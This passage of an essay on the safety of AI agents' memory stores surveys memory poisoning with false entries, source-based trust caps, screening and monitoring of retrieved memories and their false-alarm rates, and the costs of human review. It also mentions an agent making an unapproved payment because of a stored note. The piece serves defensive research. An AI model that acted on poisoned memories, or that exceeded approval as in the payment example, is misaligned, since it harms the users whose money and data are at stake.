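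Enforcement by software looks more promising. In *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026), a memory's trust score can't exceed a cap set by its source, however convincing the text. Flooding the memory with false entries always succeeded against simpler systems but never against this rule. The rule works only if the cap also applies to every summary made from the information. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) warns that labels can disappear when a model paraphrases or combines texts, and that treating everything derived from an untrusted source as untrusted could stop much of the agent's useful work.

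Karunanidhi (2026), in *Utility Under Attack*, measured that effect in a memory system from his own company. False statements making up 1.2% of the store cut accuracy from 85% to 30%. The system ranks memories partly by how trusted their source is, but the default setting made no detectable difference. A stronger setting raised accuracy from 32% to 70% when most of the untrusted content was harmless. But when the answers came from untrusted sources, the same setting excluded all the evidence, and accuracy fell to 4%. Dana's assistant would have this problem with a hotel's confirmation email, which comes from outside and may be the only record of her booking number. Karunanidhi suggests reserving a limited number of places for untrusted memories, but has not built this.

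### Who reads the store?

Al-Tawaha and colleagues' simulated medical office handled about 4,000 messages. If an assistant kept one note from each, a person who took 30 seconds per note would need about 33 hours to read them all. Spot checks are quicker but can miss rare problems. If 1.2% of the notes were false, a random sample of 50 would have a 55% chance of containing none of them, and if it did contain one, the reader would still have to recognise it as false.

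Programs can help people read through memories, but they make mistakes too. Karunanidhi's system screens new memories for hidden instructions and catches 83% of one common kind, but it accepted all 360 false statements in his test. A false statement can be worded just like a true one, so a checker needs something else to compare it with, such as the source record or an outside authority.

Al-Tawaha and colleagues instead built a monitor that examines the memories retrieved for a request before the agent answers. It caught 97% of violations in the medical office and 98% in the university one. Its F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, were only 0.69 and 0.57 respectively, which implies that about half of its warnings were false alarms. That may be acceptable if a warning only makes the agent answer without its memories, but much less so if a person has to investigate each one. In that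 case, people could concentrate on memories that the agent is about to use for an irreversible action.

Tallam adds that reviews should happen as often as the memory changes, and that reviewers should compare the agent's behaviour with an earlier baseline instead of judging each edit in isolation. A harmful change may consist of many small steps that each look reasonable.

### What the store leaves out and what it exposes

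Inspectable memory doesn't help if an agent learns by changing its weights. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* describes unreadable, unlimited weight updates as much more dangerous than text, and expresses hope that companies won't release agents that use them. It predicts open-source versions anyway, and suggests that the hardest research tasks may require such updates. Most agents now learn through text, but that could change. The danger of weight updates is also a reason to keep learning in text wherever text works well enough. Text has risks too, because an agent can easily copy its memory files, and a bad lesson in a shared store can reach every agent that reads it.

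Detailed records also threaten privacy. DeChant worries about people spying on others in their household, companies mining data about customers' lives and governments searching for dissent. Private information can also leak by accident. In an example from Al-Tawaha and colleagues, a medical assistant answers one diabetic patient's question with details from another's file. Storing memory in separate units makes it easier to restrict or delete one sensitive fact, but deleting a message for privacy still conflicts with keeping it as evidence.

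### Inspection, editing and attribution

Dana's note about confirmation shows what each of these contributes.

| | What it could do about the note | What nobody has yet measured |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Show that Dana waived one check, for one room change | How often people reading a real store would notice |
| Editing | Limit the note to that booking, or delete it | Whether a note narrowed by a person makes the agent careful again |
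| Attribution | Show, by rerunning the team booking without the note, whether it caused the unapproved payment | Whether this leads people to better corrections |

Inspecting an agent's memory can reveal a problem before it does harm, but only if the relevant memory is stored and displayed, and product displays are often incomplete. Editing the memory acts on the cause of the problem, but conclusions the agent has already drawn from it may remain. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* notes that no method yet guarantees that a deleted entry stops influencing the agent.

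Attribution addresses Tallam's objection most directly, because it tests behaviour instead of wording. It usually explains an action only after the fact, but *DriftGuard* tries to remove this delay by estimating, while the agent is working, how much each retrieved memory contributes to harmful behaviour.

The notes in Liang and colleagues' experiments were ordinary text files that anyone could have opened and read. Identifiers and source links should make it quicker to find the message behind such a note, change that note alone, and rerun the task without it. No study here compared how many harmful memories reviewers found and fixed when one group had a structured store and another had plain text.
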